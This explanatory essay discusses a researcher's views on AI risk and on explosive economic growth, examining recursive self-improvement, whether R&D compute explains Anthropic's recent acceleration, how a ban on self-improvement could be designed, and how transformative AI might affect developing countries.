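One undated comment by Tadepalli does show scepticism about a case for working on AI risk. Someone had defended longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority, with the example of monitoring asteroids. Tadepalli replied that longtermists don't give asteroids high priority and mostly work on AI risk, where the argument's premises are quite different. He compared this to a motte and bailey, in which a person defends an easy claim and then carries on as if they had defended a harder one.

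This is a good objection to that particular defence. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and finding one with a telescope is a clear achievement. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, or an equally clear way to tell whether a safety project has prevented one. But someone could accept all this and still think AI is very dangerous, so the comment doesn't show that he doubts the danger itself.

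### Explosive growth

Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. At that pace, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

The usual argument for expecting explosive growth starts from the number of researchers. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that human research capacity grows by about 5% a year, while the number of AI researchers that people could create has been growing 25-fold a year. Once AI can do research as well as humans, total research effort would grow at something like the AI rate. The post concludes that even if that rate were only fourfold a year and AI never got better than people, the world would be on track for explosive growth.

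Suppose the degree of increasing returns is 0.4, as in the earlier example. Jones's formula then implies that if research effort doubles every year, output eventually grows by about 32% a year, since 2^0.4 is about 1.32. If effort quadruples every year, output eventually grows by about 74% a year. But the formula describes the long run, and research effort couldn't quadruple every year for long, because every AI researcher needs chips and electricity.

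Critics of the argument say that something other than researchers will become the bottleneck. AI research, for example, needs computing power for experiments as well as people or AI systems to think of them. Economists often describe this with a formula in which C is computing power, L is the number of researchers and R is the research they produce together:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of C × L, so a million times as many researchers would do a thousand times as much research with the same computers. If ρ is −1, they would do only about twice as much, and adding even more researchers would barely increase it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on ρ, which economists can't yet estimate well.

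Tadepalli suggested in his 2024 reading list that factories may be a similar bottleneck outside the laboratory. That makes him sceptical of the argument's step from faster research to faster growth, which is much weaker than predicting that explosive growth won't happen. He wrote the list at least a year and a half before his comment on Matthews's post, so he may have changed his mind about this too.

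### AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones in turn. Tadepalli wrote in a comment that this relies on "an improved AI being able to design future AIs", such as one version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, building the next. Without that ability, he wrote, the process is "a total non starter". He was stating a condition for the process, not doubting that it will happen. An AI system that gets better at writing or medicine doesn't continue the chain unless it also gets better at developing AI.

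Tadepalli has since written two essays in this area, *How could we ban recursive self-improvement?* and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The first essay's title doesn't show whether he supports a ban. In the second, he takes a side in a dispute about whether AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026.

The dispute followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the earlier trend on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The estimated speedup depends on where the new trend starts. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the yearly gain of Anthropic's models nearly doubled, from about 15.5 points to 28.8. If it starts one model later, the yearly gain more than quadrupled, from 15.7 points to 67.4.

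There are several possible explanations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic may have been behind on the index and caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing. (Mythos costs about five times as much to use, a sign that it's a much larger model.) AI models may also be learning general skills that help them with many kinds of long task. Finally, AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so much more productive that they progress three times as fast. Todd doubts this last explanation, which would mean that a feedback loop had begun.

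R&D compute is all the computing power a company uses to run experiments and develop models, rather than to serve customers. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run, companies run experiments at different scales, generate artificial training data, test which ideas work and train models they never release. A company with more R&D compute can therefore find better methods as well as build a larger model, even if its researchers are no more productive than before.

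The best-known evidence that researchers have become more productive is the amount of code they write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If code has a weight of one third in producing research, for example, eight times as much code only doubles research output, by the same arithmetic that limits growth from capital alone. Some of the extra code may also be worthless. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, says researchers may write some of it because coding with AI is fun.

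Even so, METR argues that AI has probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers can do. Anthropic had said that AI's boost to its overall research and development was "well short of" a doubling. METR thinks both can be true because research also needs compute, which AI assistance doesn't increase. It guesses that overall research would run twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Under the standard formula, in which each input has a fixed weight, that implies a weight of about 0.55 for researchers and 0.45 for compute. Doubling researchers' productivity would then make research about 1.5 times as fast.

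On these numbers, R&D compute could explain "much of" Anthropic's acceleration, in the words of Tadepalli's title, while AI also made a large difference to the people using it. If a hypothetical company tripled its R&D compute while its researchers became twice as productive, the compute would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6 and the researchers by about 1.5. Research would go about 2.4 times as fast, and compute would account for slightly more than half of the change. To work out the real shares, an outsider would need to know how much compute Anthropic had added and what it was for.

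The same distinction makes a ban on recursive self-improvement hard to design. Governments could limit the size of a training run, but Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss compute thresholds often have the final run in mind. A limit on that run would still let companies use AI systems in the experiments before it. A wider ban would have to separate an AI system that designs its successor from one that helps an engineer fix a bug, and inspectors would find it hard to tell the two apart in a company where AI writes much of the code.

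### AI in poor countries

Anthropic's code figures are a good example of why the economic evaluations Tadepalli wants to design at GovAI would be useful. Lines of code are easy to count, but growth depends on how much valuable work gets done. METR also wants companies to collect better data on this and connect it to their researchers' productivity.

His other subject there is growth in developing countries. The hopeful case is that AI could solve problems that rich countries have little reason to work on. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* finds AI most promising for overcoming geographic disadvantages, especially in the tropics. AI could help researchers discover drugs and vaccines, diagnose neglected diseases, forecast the weather and breed crops that survive heat and drought. If AI made research like Embrapa's cheaper, more countries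 could afford it. But Rethink Priorities warns that these gains may improve people's lives without raising long-run growth much.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published a more worrying argument, which compares countries to cyclists in the Tour de France. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, a rider 30 seconds behind falls further back in distance, even if both pedal equally hard. By this argument, rich countries would pull further ahead when they adopt transformative AI, because poor countries would adopt it years later.

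Suppose a poor country follows the same path as a rich one, ten years later. If both grow by 2% a year, the rich country is 22% richer. If both grow by 30% a year, it is almost 14 times as rich (1.3^10 is about 13.8). Cutting the delay to five years would reduce this to 3.7 times. If growth were that fast, policies that help poor countries adopt technology sooner would therefore be worth much more than they are today.

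In this example, the poor country still gets rich, just later, so a wider gap doesn't mean that anyone becomes poorer. The calculation also assumes a fixed delay. AI might shorten it by teaching skills that engineers once had to learn in foreign factories, as Taiwan's did at RCA, but Tadepalli had earlier guessed that poor countries would be slow to adopt AI, which would work against this. The cycling comparison also leaves out a worse possibility, that some poor countries could lose income before they adopt much AI themselves. Tadepalli had hoped that they could grow by exporting services, and AI may do that work more cheaply in rich countries.
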